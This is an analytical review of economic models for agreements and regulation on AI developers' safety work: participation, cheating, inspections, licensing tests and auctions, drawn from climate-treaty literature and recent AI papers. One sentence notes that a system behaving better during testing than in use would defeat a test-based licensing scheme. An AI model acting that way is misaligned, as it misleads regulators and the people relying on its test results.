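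| Number that sign | Effort of each signatory | Payoff of each signatory | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.471 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.483 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.500 | – |

If one of the five developers refuses to sign, the other four get 0.483 by continuing the agreement and 0.461 by dissolving it, so they continue. The developer that refused gets 0.520, more than it would have got by signing. The threat to dissolve the agreement therefore fails even though nobody has private information. By the same calculation, a signatory gains by leaving any agreement with more than three members. In an agreement of three, a signatory is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the agreement captures 45% of the possible gain.

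Signatories need a response to a developer's refusal to join that will be in their own interest to carry out. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2015) find that the length of the agreement can provide one. In their model, countries also invest in green technology, and the treaty cannot specify these investments. A country that has invested is in a weaker position at the next negotiation, so short agreements discourage investment. A long agreement avoids this problem, but only a large coalition commits to one. A country therefore has a reason to join if staying out would leave the coalition too small to make a long commitment. Safety research is probably also hard to write into a contract, so the mechanism might carry over to AI if developers can make long-term commitments.

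Another possible response is to restrict trade with those who refuse. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that blocked a leading AI model would deprive its own firms of it. Barrett instead recommends separate but linked agreements for individual gases. For AI, this might mean one agreement on protecting models against theft and another on testing, so that a dispute over one would not cause the other to collapse.

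### A law as the fallback

Unlike countries, companies are subject to a government that can compel them. So the fallback for AI if talks fail could be a law requiring the same safety effort s from every developer, with no payments or trading, instead of the duties based on past conduct that Sand-Zantman and Martimort consider.

A developer of type θ would get s − s²/(2θ) under this law. This payoff peaks at θ/2, when s = θ. Under the first-best agreement with a tradable duty, every developer gets θ/2. So no developer prefers the law to the agreement, and the first best becomes attainable at any α and any s.

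A government would also be willing to carry out the threat after a failed negotiation, because a uniform standard gives higher welfare than no agreement. In the example, the best uniform standard is about 1.44 and yields welfare of 0.721 per developer, compared with 0.658 without an agreement and 0.75 at the first best. The difficulties are that the law must reach every developer and the legislature must be ready to pass it.

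### Contracts with some change the terms for others

A government may prefer to deal with developers one at a time. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies one principal that contracts with several agents when each agent's contract affects the others. The principal has to give each agent at least what that agent would get by refusing while the rest sign. If the others' contracts make refusing more attractive, the principal has a reason to buy less than is efficient, because each additional purchase from one agent raises what it must pay the others.

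Take the five identical developers again, and a government that values each unit of their safety at 1. Its separate offers are public.

| | Effort of each | Payment to each | Developer's payoff | Government's net per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts | 0.72 | 0 | 0.461 | 0.72 |
| Separate offers | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.741 | 1.22 |
| One offer that all must accept | 2.00 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 1.54 |

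When the government makes separate offers, a developer that refuses still benefits from the other four contracts, which raises the value of refusing from 0.461 to 0.741. The government then contracts for only 1.72 units from each developer, although 2 would be efficient. It gets more safety for less money if it adds a clause that cancels every contract when any developer refuses. Segal proves that such a clause leads to an efficient outcome whenever contracts with some agents benefit those who refuse. He also shows that secret offers lead to the same result as separate public ones if an agent's gain from the others' contracts doesn't depend on whether it has its own, as is the case here.

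The clause again depends on commitment. If one developer did refuse, the government would gain by contracting with the other four anyway.

A unanimity clause can also fail by accident. Segal supposes that each agent fails to respond with some small probability, for example because its reply is lost in the mail. Unless that probability shrinks at least as fast as the number of agents grows, someone will almost certainly fail to respond when there are many agents, and the principal can no longer make the whole agreement depend on each of them. With a 1% chance of failure, five developers all respond 95% of the time, but 200 would all respond only 13% of the time. Having few leading AI developers therefore makes a unanimity clause more practical, although it made balancing the fund harder.

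Segal's model also allows contracts that harm those who refuse them. The harshest response to a refusal is then to trade as much as possible with everyone else. His examples include the sale of a single object, such as a nuclear weapon or a patent. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti analysed such sales in 1996 and showed that a seller can collect money from parties that receive nothing.

Suppose an owner can sell exclusive access to a large computing cluster. Access is worth 3 to the developer that gets it and costs the rival 4. The owner can get at most 7 by selling, since the buyer gains 3 and avoids a loss of 4. But it can collect 8 by not selling, if each developer pays 4 to keep the other from getting access. The threat is credible because if one developer refused to pay, the owner could sell to the other for 3.

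A regulator that allocates something developers compete for could use the same principle by giving a refusing developer's share to those that signed. This would penalize refusal without anyone doing less safety work. Reallocating shares this way would be unwise if the thing being allocated were dangerous in a rival's hands. The principle also rewards an owner for acquiring things that others will pay it not to sell.

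### Cheating after signing

A developer can also sign the agreement and then break it. This is tempting for developers that only pay a fee. They make the same effort inside the agreement as outside it, so if the fee is due after everyone has done the year's work, they can keep the money. Martimort and Sand-Zantman note a similar order of events in the Kyoto Protocol, where 38 developed countries committed to emission levels before any system of contributions existed.

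They model the problem by repeating the agreement indefinitely. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a developer gives to the next period relative to the current one. If a developer cheats, the others find out at the end of the period and return to the no-agreement outcome for good. The cheater thus enjoys the others' full effort for one period. To prevent cheating, the agreement must give each type at least

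U₀(θ) + (1 − δ)(1 − α)(E − αm)

The first term is the payoff without an agreement, as in the participation constraint. The second is what the cheater gains from one more period of the others' extra effort. If δ is 1, the second term disappears.

At the first best, average effort E is m and the least efficient developer gets θmin/2. Inserting both, and dividing by (1 − α)/2, gives

(1 + α)θmin ≥ 2m(1 − δ + δα)

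For θ uniform on [1, 2], this is 1 + α ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 3δα. Collecting the terms in α,

α ≤ (3δ − 2)/(3δ − 1)

The limit is 0.5 when δ = 1, as before. It falls to 0.41 when δ = 0.9, and when δ < 2/3 the first best cannot be achieved at any α.

Martimort and Sand-Zantman's 2013 working paper gives a higher limit for this distribution, 1 − 1/(2δ), or 0.44 at δ = 0.9. Its proof assumes that a developer that cheats withholds its payment but still makes an effort that appears on the menu, which is at least 1 at the first best. A developer already breaking the agreement would rather drop its effort to αθ, which yields the lower limit. The lower limit seems safer for AI, where a company could cut its safety work and stop paying at the same time.

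Above the limit, developers can still agree on a smaller tradable duty, but the duty shrinks as δ falls.

| δ | Highest α at which the first best is attainable | Largest enforceable duty at α = 0.65 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.275 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 1.12 | 47% |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 23% |

Below about 0.62, no tradable duty above the no-agreement average of 0.975 is enforceable at this α.

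In the full schedule with strong distortions, Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that limited enforcement reduces the effort of even the most efficient developers, who would otherwise make first-best effort. A cheater can enjoy the common benefit these developers create for a period, so the regulator has a reason to limit their contribution. More developers are also on the flat part of the schedule.

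The value of δ depends largely on how quickly the others notice and respond. If a developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a one-year delay gives a δ of about 0.9, and a four-year delay gives about 2/3. A chance that punishment never comes also lowers δ. A developer that saw a one-in-three chance each period of winning the race before the others could react would have a δ of at most 2/3, even if it were perfectly patient.

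Collecting fees at the start of the period removes part of the problem. If every developer pays its fee into an account before work begins, the others learn of a missing payment in time to withhold their own effort. The account holder then pays subsidies only for work that an inspector has verified. A developer on the flat option has no way to cheat once it has paid, though all the developers must trust the account holder.

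### What a refusal reveals

When a developer refuses to join an agreement, the others may learn something about it. This has no consequences in Martimort and Sand-Zantman's model because the benefits of safety are additive. A developer outside an agreement therefore chooses αθ regardless of what it believes about the others.

The simplification fails if one developer's best choice of effort depends on another's effort. Suppose developer A, without an agreement, would make an effort of either 0.2 or 0.8, and B considers these equally likely. B bases its own effort on the effort it expects from A. If A would refuse the agreement only when its effort would be 0.2, then B expects 0.2 after a refusal, instead of the average of 0.5.

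Whether this helps A depends on how B responds. If B makes up for part of what A leaves undone, say by choosing 1 minus half of A's effort, the news raises B's effort from 0.75 to 0.9. A gains from revealing itself, so refusing becomes more attractive. If B instead fears falling behind a careless rival and chooses 0.5 plus half of A's effort, the news lowers B's effort from 0.75 to 0.6. Refusing then hurts A, so an agreement is easier to reach. The second response seems more likely among companies that compete closely.

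Cramton and Palfrey (1995) built this kind of learning into the participation constraint. When a party vetoes the agreement, the others revise their beliefs about that party and play the fallback with those new beliefs, so a regulator has to ask which types would gain from a veto given what it would reveal. Celik and Peters (2011) showed that the best attainable outcome may require some types to refuse. Their refusal conveys information that changes what everybody does afterwards, and no agreement that all types accept can reproduce this effect. Most of the models so far consider only agreements that everyone signs, so they can miss the best one.

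### Side deals

Developers that sign may also make private deals with one another. Under the two-option menu, those on the incentive option have no reason to trade duties among themselves, but a deal between a developer on the flat option and one on the incentive option can still be profitable. At α = 0.65, a developer with θ = 1 takes the flat option, makes an effort of 0.65 and earns no subsidy. It could raise its effort to 1 and let a developer on the incentive option report all of this work as its own. The two would receive 0.35 in subsidy and have 0.289 to share after the cost of the extra effort. If every developer on the flat option did this, the fund would owe 30% more than it had collected.

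In the extreme case, all developers but one choose the flat option and pass their work through the remaining developer. The fund then collects about 0.14 per developer and owes 0.525. A merger or a joint safety laboratory could legally produce the same result. The regulator can limit the damage by paying each developer only for work on its own models. Tests of one model are hard to pass off as tests of another, so AI may be less exposed to this problem than a carbon market. But research shared by several companies would be difficult to assign to any one of them.

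Developers could also agree on what to tell the regulator. Laffont and Martimort (1997, 2000) model such side contracts between agents who don't know each other's types. Each agent has a reason to mislead its partners about its costs, just as it has a reason to mislead the regulator, and this limits what they can gain by colluding. In the 2000 paper, where types are correlated, collusion still stops the principal from using one agent's report to remove all of another's rent. The benefit of comparing reports then fades gradually as the correlation weakens, as it does with confidential talks.

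### Developers that can move

A law that applies when talks fail is no threat to a developer that can leave the country at low cost. If the other developers must meet the uniform standard of 1.44, a developer with θ = 1 that moves abroad gets 0.716 before moving costs, compared with 0.5 from the first-best agreement. It stays only if moving costs at least 0.216.

An AI developer that relocates may still put people in its old country at risk, so the government loses control over the developer without making the country safer. Relocation matters less when a factory pollutes a local river, because the harm leaves with the company. Ahlvik and Liski study the corresponding problem in climate policy, where a firm that relocates keeps emitting elsewhere and has private information about its own situation.

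For the costly developer in the first example, a safety level of 2 costs 4 to provide and is worth 8 to the government. Suppose that half of such developers can move at a cost of 1 and provide no safety afterwards, and the other half cannot move. The government does not know which developers can move.

If the government requires a level of 2 and pays nothing, the half of developers that can move will leave, and it gets 4 on average. It can keep everyone by paying each developer 3, which nets 5 on average, but half of the money goes to developers that would have stayed anyway. If it knew which developers could move, it would pay only them and net 6.5. A menu of contracts cannot separate the two groups, because both have the same safety costs and so value every option equally. Paying everyone is worth it only if more than three eighths of developers can move. Once the payment is offered, every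 developer has a reason to say it is thinking of leaving.

A government with a large market does better to impose the standard on every model sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based, than to pay developers. A developer can then avoid the standard by moving only if it also gives up those customers. The credibility problem that Barrett raised applies here too, because the government has to be willing to exclude a product that its residents want.

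### Committing before the negotiation

A developer or government can also act alone before any agreement exists, by committing to more safety whatever the others do. Eisenack and Kähler say the conventional wisdom in environmental economics is that moving first does not benefit a country, because the others free ride. Private information can change this conclusion.

Helm and Wirl model a proposer bargaining with a partner whose willingness to pay is hidden. In the 2016 version of their work on unilateral action, they find that committing before negotiations to cut emissions always reduces total emissions, contrary to an earlier result by Hoel. They attribute this to each type of partner having a different payoff from refusing.

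The same thing happens in the earlier two-party example, where the partner's hidden θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the proposer, which would choose an effort of 0.5 on its own, commits to at least 0.8 with or without a contract.

| Expected values | No contract | Contract | Contract after committing to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Proposer's payoff | 0.375 | 0.490 | 0.379 |
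| Partner's payoff | 0.417 | 0.479 | 0.602 |

The commitment raises total safety if the partner's θ is below 0.65 and leaves it unchanged if θ is higher. But the proposer loses almost everything it would have gained from the contract, because a partner that refuses now gets 0.8 units from the proposer instead of 0.5, so the contract has to offer it more. The commitment is still worthwhile for a proposer that also acts on behalf of bystanders, if the bystanders value each unit of safety at more than about 0.64.

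Helm and Wirl also find that the proposer often wants to do more than the contract requires, and the example suggests why. With a partner of θ = 0.1, the contract requires 0.3 units from each party. At that point, another unit is worth 0.5 to the proposer and costs it 0.3, so it gains by providing up to 0.5 units. A company that exceeds its safety obligations may therefore be acting in its own interest rather than out of generosity.

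Konrad and Thum (2011), in *Unilateral Action and Negotiations about Climate Policy*, reach the opposite conclusion about moving first. They study climate negotiations in which the costs of cutting emissions are hidden. A unilateral commitment to large cuts leaves less to gain from cooperation, which makes an efficient agreement less likely. In the example, too, efficient cooperation with a partner of θ = 1 adds 0.625 to the two parties' joint payoff without the commitment and only 0.37 with it. A smaller gain is more easily lost to information rents or negotiating costs.

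The two findings are compatible because Helm and Wirl measure total emissions, while Konrad and Thum measure the chance of an efficient agreement. The two papers also differ in what information is hidden. Whether a developer should move first depends largely on how likely it thinks a contract is. If a contract follows, committing to 0.8 adds 0.17 units of safety on average and leaves the proposer 0.11 worse off. If none follows, the same commitment adds 0.3 units and leaves the proposer 0.045 worse off.

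## Models written for AI developers

Models written specifically for AI mostly avoid the problem of developers acting outside an agreement. They assume that the regulator can keep a product off the market, so a developer that refuses the terms cannot carry on as before. Most of them also treat one developer at a time. This leaves out the spillovers between developers but allows more detail about what a developer knows and how a regulator can test its product. (The worked examples with round numbers are illustrations and do not come from the papers.)

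### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a single developer that sells licences for an AI system over two periods. The system may harm people who do not use it. The developer hides how much harm it expects. This expectation is an opinion rather than a secret fact, because the developer and the regulator would still disagree if each knew the other's view. The regulator can tax licences or limit their number, and the developer cannot opt out of the rules.

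In the first period the developer can sell to everybody or run a beta test by selling to a limited sample of users. A larger sample is more likely to produce information about the harm, and everyone sees the result. In the second period the developer either releases the system to everybody or withdraws it.

Suppose a licence is worth 10 to each user and the developer charges 10. Each licence causes other people harm of either 2 or 38. Society considers the two equally likely and so expects harm of 20, which makes immediate release a mistake. A test may still be worthwhile. Each test user costs society 20 − 10 = 10 on balance. If the harm turns out to be 2, release in the second period gains 8 per person, and since the chance of this is one half, the information is worth 4 per person. If a test on a share m of the population produces information with probability √m, and both periods count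 equally, the best test maximises

4√m − 10m, which gives m = 4%

The developer, left alone, bears none of the harm in this example and sells to everybody at once.

The usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. This works if the developer agrees with society about the risk, because it then makes the same calculation as the regulator and tests on 4% of the population. But a developer that puts the chance of high harm at one in four expects to pay only 11 per licence. Each test user costs it 1, and it values the information at 6 per person, so it wants to "test" on the whole population. A developer that puts the chance at one in ten expects to pay 5.6 and sees no need to test.

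The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of the harm in advance, which is 20 per licence during the test and 2 or 38 after a successful one. This corrects the release decision, because the developer's opinion no longer affects what it pays. The test is still too large, because a developer that puts the chance of high harm at one in four expects good news from the test more often than society does, and so tests on 9%. To bring the test down to 4%, the regulator would have to charge this developer 25 per licence, but only 20 if the developer shared society's view. Every developer would then claim to share that view in order to pay 20. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best single tax rate is a compromise between the different beliefs and generally does not produce the right test size.

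The proposed solution is a two-stage limit on sales. The regulator allows immediate release if it considers the expected harm small enough. Otherwise it limits the number of test licences, to 4% in the example, and uses the test results to decide between full release and withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to sell at least that many test licences, so they all sell exactly the limit whatever they believe. The regulator achieves the first best using only its own estimate of the harm.

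The rule can ignore the developer's belief because the model measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so the regulator has nothing useful to learn from the developer's optimism. Hidden costs, by contrast, affect how much safety a developer should provide. If the optimism came from internal tests that the regulator had not seen, a regulator who set a 4% limit would be ignoring useful evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues accept this, and write that harm-based payments perform well when developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce liability.

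The result also holds only if developers are at least as optimistic as society. Guerreiro and colleagues call their policy mandatory testing, but formally it is an upper limit on licences. A developer that was more worried than the regulator and bore part of the harm itself could sell fewer licences than the limit and produce less information.

Release must also be reversible. If it is not, the second period no longer matters and the regulator can only approve or forbid the system at the start. This is a serious restriction for AI, because nobody can withdraw a model once copies are public.

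Taxes fail when the rate per licence is constant. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues construct a tax that takes at least all of the developer's revenue unless it sells the efficient number of licences. This tax works as well as the limit, but it is in effect a limit itself.

Limited liability strengthens the case for the limit on sales. Suppose the developer agrees with society about the risk but cannot pay more than the 10 it earned on a licence. It then expects to pay 2 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 6, so it releases the system to everybody. The limit on sales still works because it does not depend on collecting damages. It also works if users overlook harm to themselves and therefore pay too much, which gives the developer another reason to release the system too widely.

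Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer limiting deployment to learn about risks. In their model, an unregulated developer does this only when it bears enough of the harm itself.

The model takes the system's harmfulness as given, so a developer can find out how harmful the system is but cannot make it safer. A regulator can therefore use the rule to decide when to allow a release, but not to get more safety work done.

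### When the developer learns in private

Test results may not be public. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a single developer that learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits during development, which is irreversible. The developer and the regulator start with the same beliefs, but the regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The regulator can set any schedule of taxes and subsidies based on how far development has gone, and the developer can decline to take part.

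Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome for the regulator across all the ways the developer could learn. They prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development achieves this. Up to the limit, further development does not raise the developer's tax.

Without a marginal tax, the developer is free to react to bad news. The model assumes that the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same beliefs. If the developer learns enough to want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere.

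The limit deals with the opposite case, in which the developer is optimistic enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would stop. Suppose that if the technology is safe, everyone gains 1 from one more step of development, and if it is harmful, the developer loses 9 and society loses 39. The developer continues as long as it puts the chance of harm below 10%, but the regulator would want that chance to be below 2.5%. If disasters are rare and large, each year without one makes the developer a little more confident, and its estimate can stay between those two figures for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under many policies without a hard limit, such as a constant tax on each unit of development, such learning can make the regulator's losses arbitrarily large.

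The regulator sets the fee so that a developer that expects to learn nothing is barely willing to take part. A developer that can learn also accepts, because it does better by being able to stop if it gets bad news. If the regulator also learns about the risks, it should adjust the limit as its beliefs change.

The fee and the limit remain optimal when the regulator is also unsure of the developer's payoff. This is useful for AI because a regulator knows little about what a developer gains from a capability. But preparing for the worst case is cautious. A regulator with some idea of how developers learn could do better on average with a more flexible policy, but could do much worse if that idea is wrong.

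Both policies resemble the "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies try out products under supervision. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology by 2020, and that the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI.

### Staking money on a test

When a regulator approves systems on the basis of a test, a system that does not meet the requirement may still pass by luck. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, make the provider pay to take the test, so that only a provider with good reason to expect a pass will want to take it. The provider knows how its system behaves, while the regulator sees only the system's answers on a sample of test items.

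Suppose a licence allows a provider to earn 100, and a system that fails the requirement has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the test is free, the provider of such a system expects to gain 5 by taking it. With an entry fee of 5, it expects to gain nothing and stays away, while a provider whose system passes 80% of the time still expects to net 75. In general, to deter providers whose systems fail the requirement, the chance of a false pass must not exceed the fee divided by the licence's maximum value.

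In a second version the provider bets on its own system one item at a time. Suppose the system must respond safely to more than 80% of test items. The provider pays a stake of 1 and receives a licence that also starts at 1. It chooses a bet size λ. Each safe response multiplies the licence by 1 + 0.2λ and each unsafe one multiplies it by 1 − 0.8λ. With λ = 0.5, these factors are 1.1 and 0.6. A system that is safe exactly 80% of the time can expect

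0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1

so the bet is fair at the threshold. It is favourable above the threshold and unfavourable below it.

| True share of safe responses | Expected licence after 20 items | Chance of at least recovering the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 11% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.65 | 87% |

With this bet size, the provider needs at least 17 safe responses out of 20 to recover its stake. The regulator also caps the licence, since no market is worth an unlimited amount. A cap of 5 would lower the expected value for the 90% system to 2.44. A provider only slightly above the threshold can stay below the cap by choosing a smaller bet, and still have a small expected profit.

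Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one if and only if the set of non-compliant test results is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

Many natural requirements fail this condition. Suppose a system must respond safely more than 70% of the time in each of two areas, cyberattacks and biological weapons. System A scores 100% and 60%, and system B scores 60% and 100%, so neither complies. A provider that sends each query to A or B at random scores 80% in both areas and complies. But the expected value of any licence for the mixture is the average of its values for A and B. If the fee keeps out A and B, it also keeps out the mixture, along with any single system that scores 80% in both areas. The regulator must therefore either exclude some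 compliant providers or admit some non-compliant ones. Checklists that require a system to pass every item usually have this problem, but a threshold for a single average does not.

Their experiments use much simpler systems than the most advanced AI models. In one, image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the picture's background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant classifier's licence grew to the cap, while the non-compliant classifier's licence never recovered the fee.

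The fee deters a provider only if the licence covers everything it gains by entering the market. A developer may also gain investors, data or a lead over its rivals, and may accept an expected loss on the licence to get them. The guarantee also holds only on average. In the example, a provider with a 90% system still has a 13% chance of losing part of its stake, which might deter a small company that dislikes risk. The test items must resemble actual use, so a system that behaves better during testing would defeat the scheme.

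### Inspections

A provider's knowledge of its own system is a hidden type. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models hidden actions instead. A principal has separate contracts with several developers and cannot see whether each has taken a costly safety step. It pays each developer a share of that developer's results. It can also inspect some developers at random, and an inspection reveals whether the developer took the step. Any developer can turn down its contract.

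A developer that skips the safety step loses its payment if an inspection catches it or an accident occurs. Suppose the payment is 10, the step costs 2 and skipping it causes an accident 1% of the time. The developer takes the step only if it would otherwise lose the payment at least 20% of the time. Accidents account for 1%, so the principal has to inspect about 19% of the time. If the principal raises the payment to 20, it has to inspect only about 9% of the time. The higher payment saves a tenth of an inspection on average and costs an extra 10, so it is worthwhile only if an inspection costs about 100 or more.

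When accidents are rare enough, payment alone cannot motivate a developer to prevent them. If the best results a developer can produce are worth 50 on average, paying it the whole 50 would not persuade it to spend 2 on preventing an accident with a probability below 4%. As long as the only penalty is the loss of payment, the rare disasters that concern AI regulators therefore require some form of inspection.

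Fallah and Jordan prove that the developer's payment rises if inspections or the safety step become more expensive. The principal inspects less often when inspections are more expensive. A more expensive safety step can lead the principal to inspect more or less often, because the higher payment may itself keep the developer compliant.

The contracts affect one another only through the number of inspectors. Fallah and Jordan give an efficient method for dividing inspections among developers. In their case study, the developers differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the principal may leave many of the expensive ones uninspected. It then has to pay those developers more to keep them compliant, because a skipped safety step counts as an infinite loss in the model. Developers therefore have a reason to make themselves hard to inspect. A safety agreement would need to require access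 for inspectors instead of adjusting to whatever access each developer allows.

The principal in this model is a buyer who benefits from what developers produce, so the model fits a government that purchases AI systems better than one that only regulates them. The principal knows each developer's type. If a developer also hid its cost for the safety step, the principal could not calculate how often it must inspect.

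### An auction for compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models a regulator that makes developers compete on safety. Each developer privately knows what it would gain from deploying its model and from an extra reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The regulator sets a minimum level of compliance and bars any model below it. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the reward to the more compliant model in each pair. This is an all-pay auction, in which every participant pays its bid whether or not it wins. The bid is the money a developer spends on making its model compliant.

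With only a minimum standard, no developer spends more than it costs to meet the minimum. Bornstein and colleagues prove that every participating developer spends more when the reward is added. Suppose meeting the minimum costs 0.5, on a scale where no developer's total gain exceeds 1. A developer that gains 0.6 from deployment and values the reward at 0.2 would spend 0.5 under the minimum standard alone and keep 0.1. If developers' total gains are uniformly distributed, it would spend 0.555 in the auction, win the reward 55% of the time and keep 0.155 on average.

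In the reported simulations, the auction raises spending on compliance by 20% and participation by 15%, compared with a minimum standard alone. The simulations drew developers' gains from assumed distributions, and no company took part. How much safer the models become depends on how effective the extra spending is.

Recalculating both effects from the printed formulas gives a more mixed picture. The results for uniformly distributed gains are

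| Cost of meeting the minimum | Share that participates, minimum only | Share that participates, auction | Extra spending per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 68% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 39% | 12% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 10% | 10% |

Extra spending reaches 20% only when the minimum is fairly cheap to meet. The increase in participation peaks at about 9 percentage points here, and at about 10 with the bell-shaped distribution that Bornstein and colleagues also use. The reported 15% therefore seems too high if it means percentage points. The relative increase is sometimes below 15% and sometimes far above it. The formulas also count every developer whose total gain exceeds the cost of the minimum as a participant, although some of these developers would lose by entering.

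The comparison also favours the auction because only the auction offers a reward. Suppose the regulator instead paid half of the reward to every developer that met the minimum, which would cost the same per participant as the auction. When the minimum costs 0.5, about 42% of developers would then participate, compared with 39% in the auction. The money attracts the additional developers, but in the auction they spend part of it on extra compliance work to compete. The auction is therefore useful for raising safety above the minimum rather than for increasing participation.

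The model also assumes that the same spending buys the same compliance for every developer and that everyone knows this relationship. Developers therefore have private information about their benefits but not about their costs. The only evidence about costs is a case study of a classifier that predicts gender from photographs. Raising the share of minority-group pictures in its training data from 5% to 50% cut a measure of unfairness from about 23 to 9. This supports the assumption that more compliance costs more, but not the assumption that it costs every developer the same.

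A developer in the auction cares about rivals' safety only because it affects who wins the reward. It gains nothing when a rival's AI becomes safer, so the auction model cannot show how developers would respond if they could rely on each other's safety work.

### Rules that reach only some developers

Bornstein and colleagues also describe a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) in which one developer builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a specialised use. In that model, safety regulation can backfire if it applies to only one developer, but can improve safety if it applies to both.

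A simple example shows how this can happen without private information. The general-purpose developer moves first and gains 1 from each unit of safety in the finished product. Providing g units costs it g²/2. The specialist gains nothing from safety and adds none. The general-purpose developer therefore provides 1 unit, for a net gain of 0.5.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.8 units of safety. The general-purpose developer can provide none and let the specialist provide all 0.8. This raises the general-purpose developer's payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, but safety falls from 1 to 0.8. Any requirement between 0.5 and 1 has this effect. A requirement above 1 raises safety as long as the specialist stays in business. If the minimum of 0.8 also applies to the general-purpose system, its developer goes back to providing 1.

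The same problem could affect a voluntary agreement that only some companies in a supply chain have signed. Paying one company for safety work may lead another to do less of it, and a regulator that measured only the work of the company it paid would not notice.

### Races between developers

Competition can also make private information harder to obtain. Callander and Li (2024) studied a regulator that depends on better-informed firms for information about a technology. According to an earlier version of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's (2025) paper on the testing model, Callander and Li found that more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information and less likely that it will approve beneficial innovations.

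Models of AI races generally focus on how developers behave towards one another, with no regulator offering them a menu of contracts. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research adds to a disaster risk that all developers share, and others see a developer's internal capabilities only after a lag. The lag would make cheating on an agreement more attractive, because the others would respond later.

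The same paper cites Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who study how incomplete information about developers' differing capabilities affects their investment in safety. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who model two firms that watch each other's progress and cannot restart once they stop. In both cases, the important information is how far ahead a rival is. The climate models have no equivalent, because a country gains no advantage by hiding how close it is to finishing.

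*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players who would suffer equally from a disaster. It leaves races with more players, and players with different losses, to future work. A menu of contracts is meant to deal with such differences between players.

### Combinations that these models leave out

| Model | Developers | What is hidden | What the regulator uses | A developer that refuses | Results |
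|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | One | Beliefs about harm | Taxes, or limits on sales | Cannot refuse | Proved |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | One | What it learns during development | Fee and limit on development | Does not develop | Proved |
| Singh and colleagues | One at a time | How its system behaves | Entry fee and licence tied to test results | Stays off the market | Proved, with small experiments |
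| Fallah and Jordan | Several, with shared inspectors | Whether it took a safety step | Payments and inspections | Gets no payment | Proved, with a case study |
| Bornstein and colleagues | Several competitors | What deployment and the reward are worth | Minimum standard and reward | Cannot deploy | Proved, with simulated gains |

None of these models combines several AI developers who benefit from one another's safety work, private information about what safety costs each developer or how much each values it, and the option to refuse an agreement and stay in the market. Martimort and Sand-Zantman's climate model includes spillovers, private costs and the right to refuse, but it has no race, no testing and no uncertainty about how dangerous a product is. New papers on AI regulation come out often, so one that combines all of these features may already exist.

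The table also has no model in which several developers hide both their types and their actions. None gives the regulator private information about harm, although a government institute that tests AI systems confidentially would have some. The race models that include hidden progress do not specify what payments would persuade a developer to reveal it.

Adding a second developer could change the testing rule considerably. In the example, keeping a person out of the first-period test saves society 10 because that person does not use the system. Suppose a rival outside the regulator's reach sells a system with the same risks. If the 96% of people who cannot join the test buy from the rival instead, the harm still happens, and the regulator has limited its own developer's sales without making anyone safer.

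If the rival is also under the regulator's authority and the two systems are similar, the regulator needs to test only one, because that test also provides information about the other. The developer chosen for the test can sell licences at 10 each while its rival waits. Both developers would therefore have a reason to tell the regulator whatever made them more likely to be chosen.

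## Experiments and records from other industries

The contracts described so far assume that people choose the option that pays them best, and that whoever writes the contract can predict the choice. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratories, and British utility regulators offered menus to real companies for more than a decade. None of this evidence comes from AI developers. (Calculations from published averages, and the examples with round numbers, are this reference's own.)

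### Menus in the laboratory

In *Do sellers offer menus of contracts to separate buyer types?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2015) tested in an experiment with 954 participants whether people use menus when they should in theory. The figures here come from their 2013 discussion paper with the same title. The seller plays the regulator's role because it makes the offer without knowing the other side's type.

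Each seller could sell a buyer one of two goods, which cost the seller nothing. Good A was worth 100 to a high-type buyer and 40 to a low-type buyer. Good B was worth 40 to a high type and 30 to a low type. The two types were equally likely, and each pair traded only once.

The best menu offers good B at 30 and good A at 90. The low type gains nothing and the high type keeps a rent of 10, the same pattern as in the regulator's two-type menu. The seller earns 60 on average from this menu, compared with 50 from offering only good A at 100. In a second version of the experiment, the low type valued good A at 70, and the best offer was good A alone at 70.

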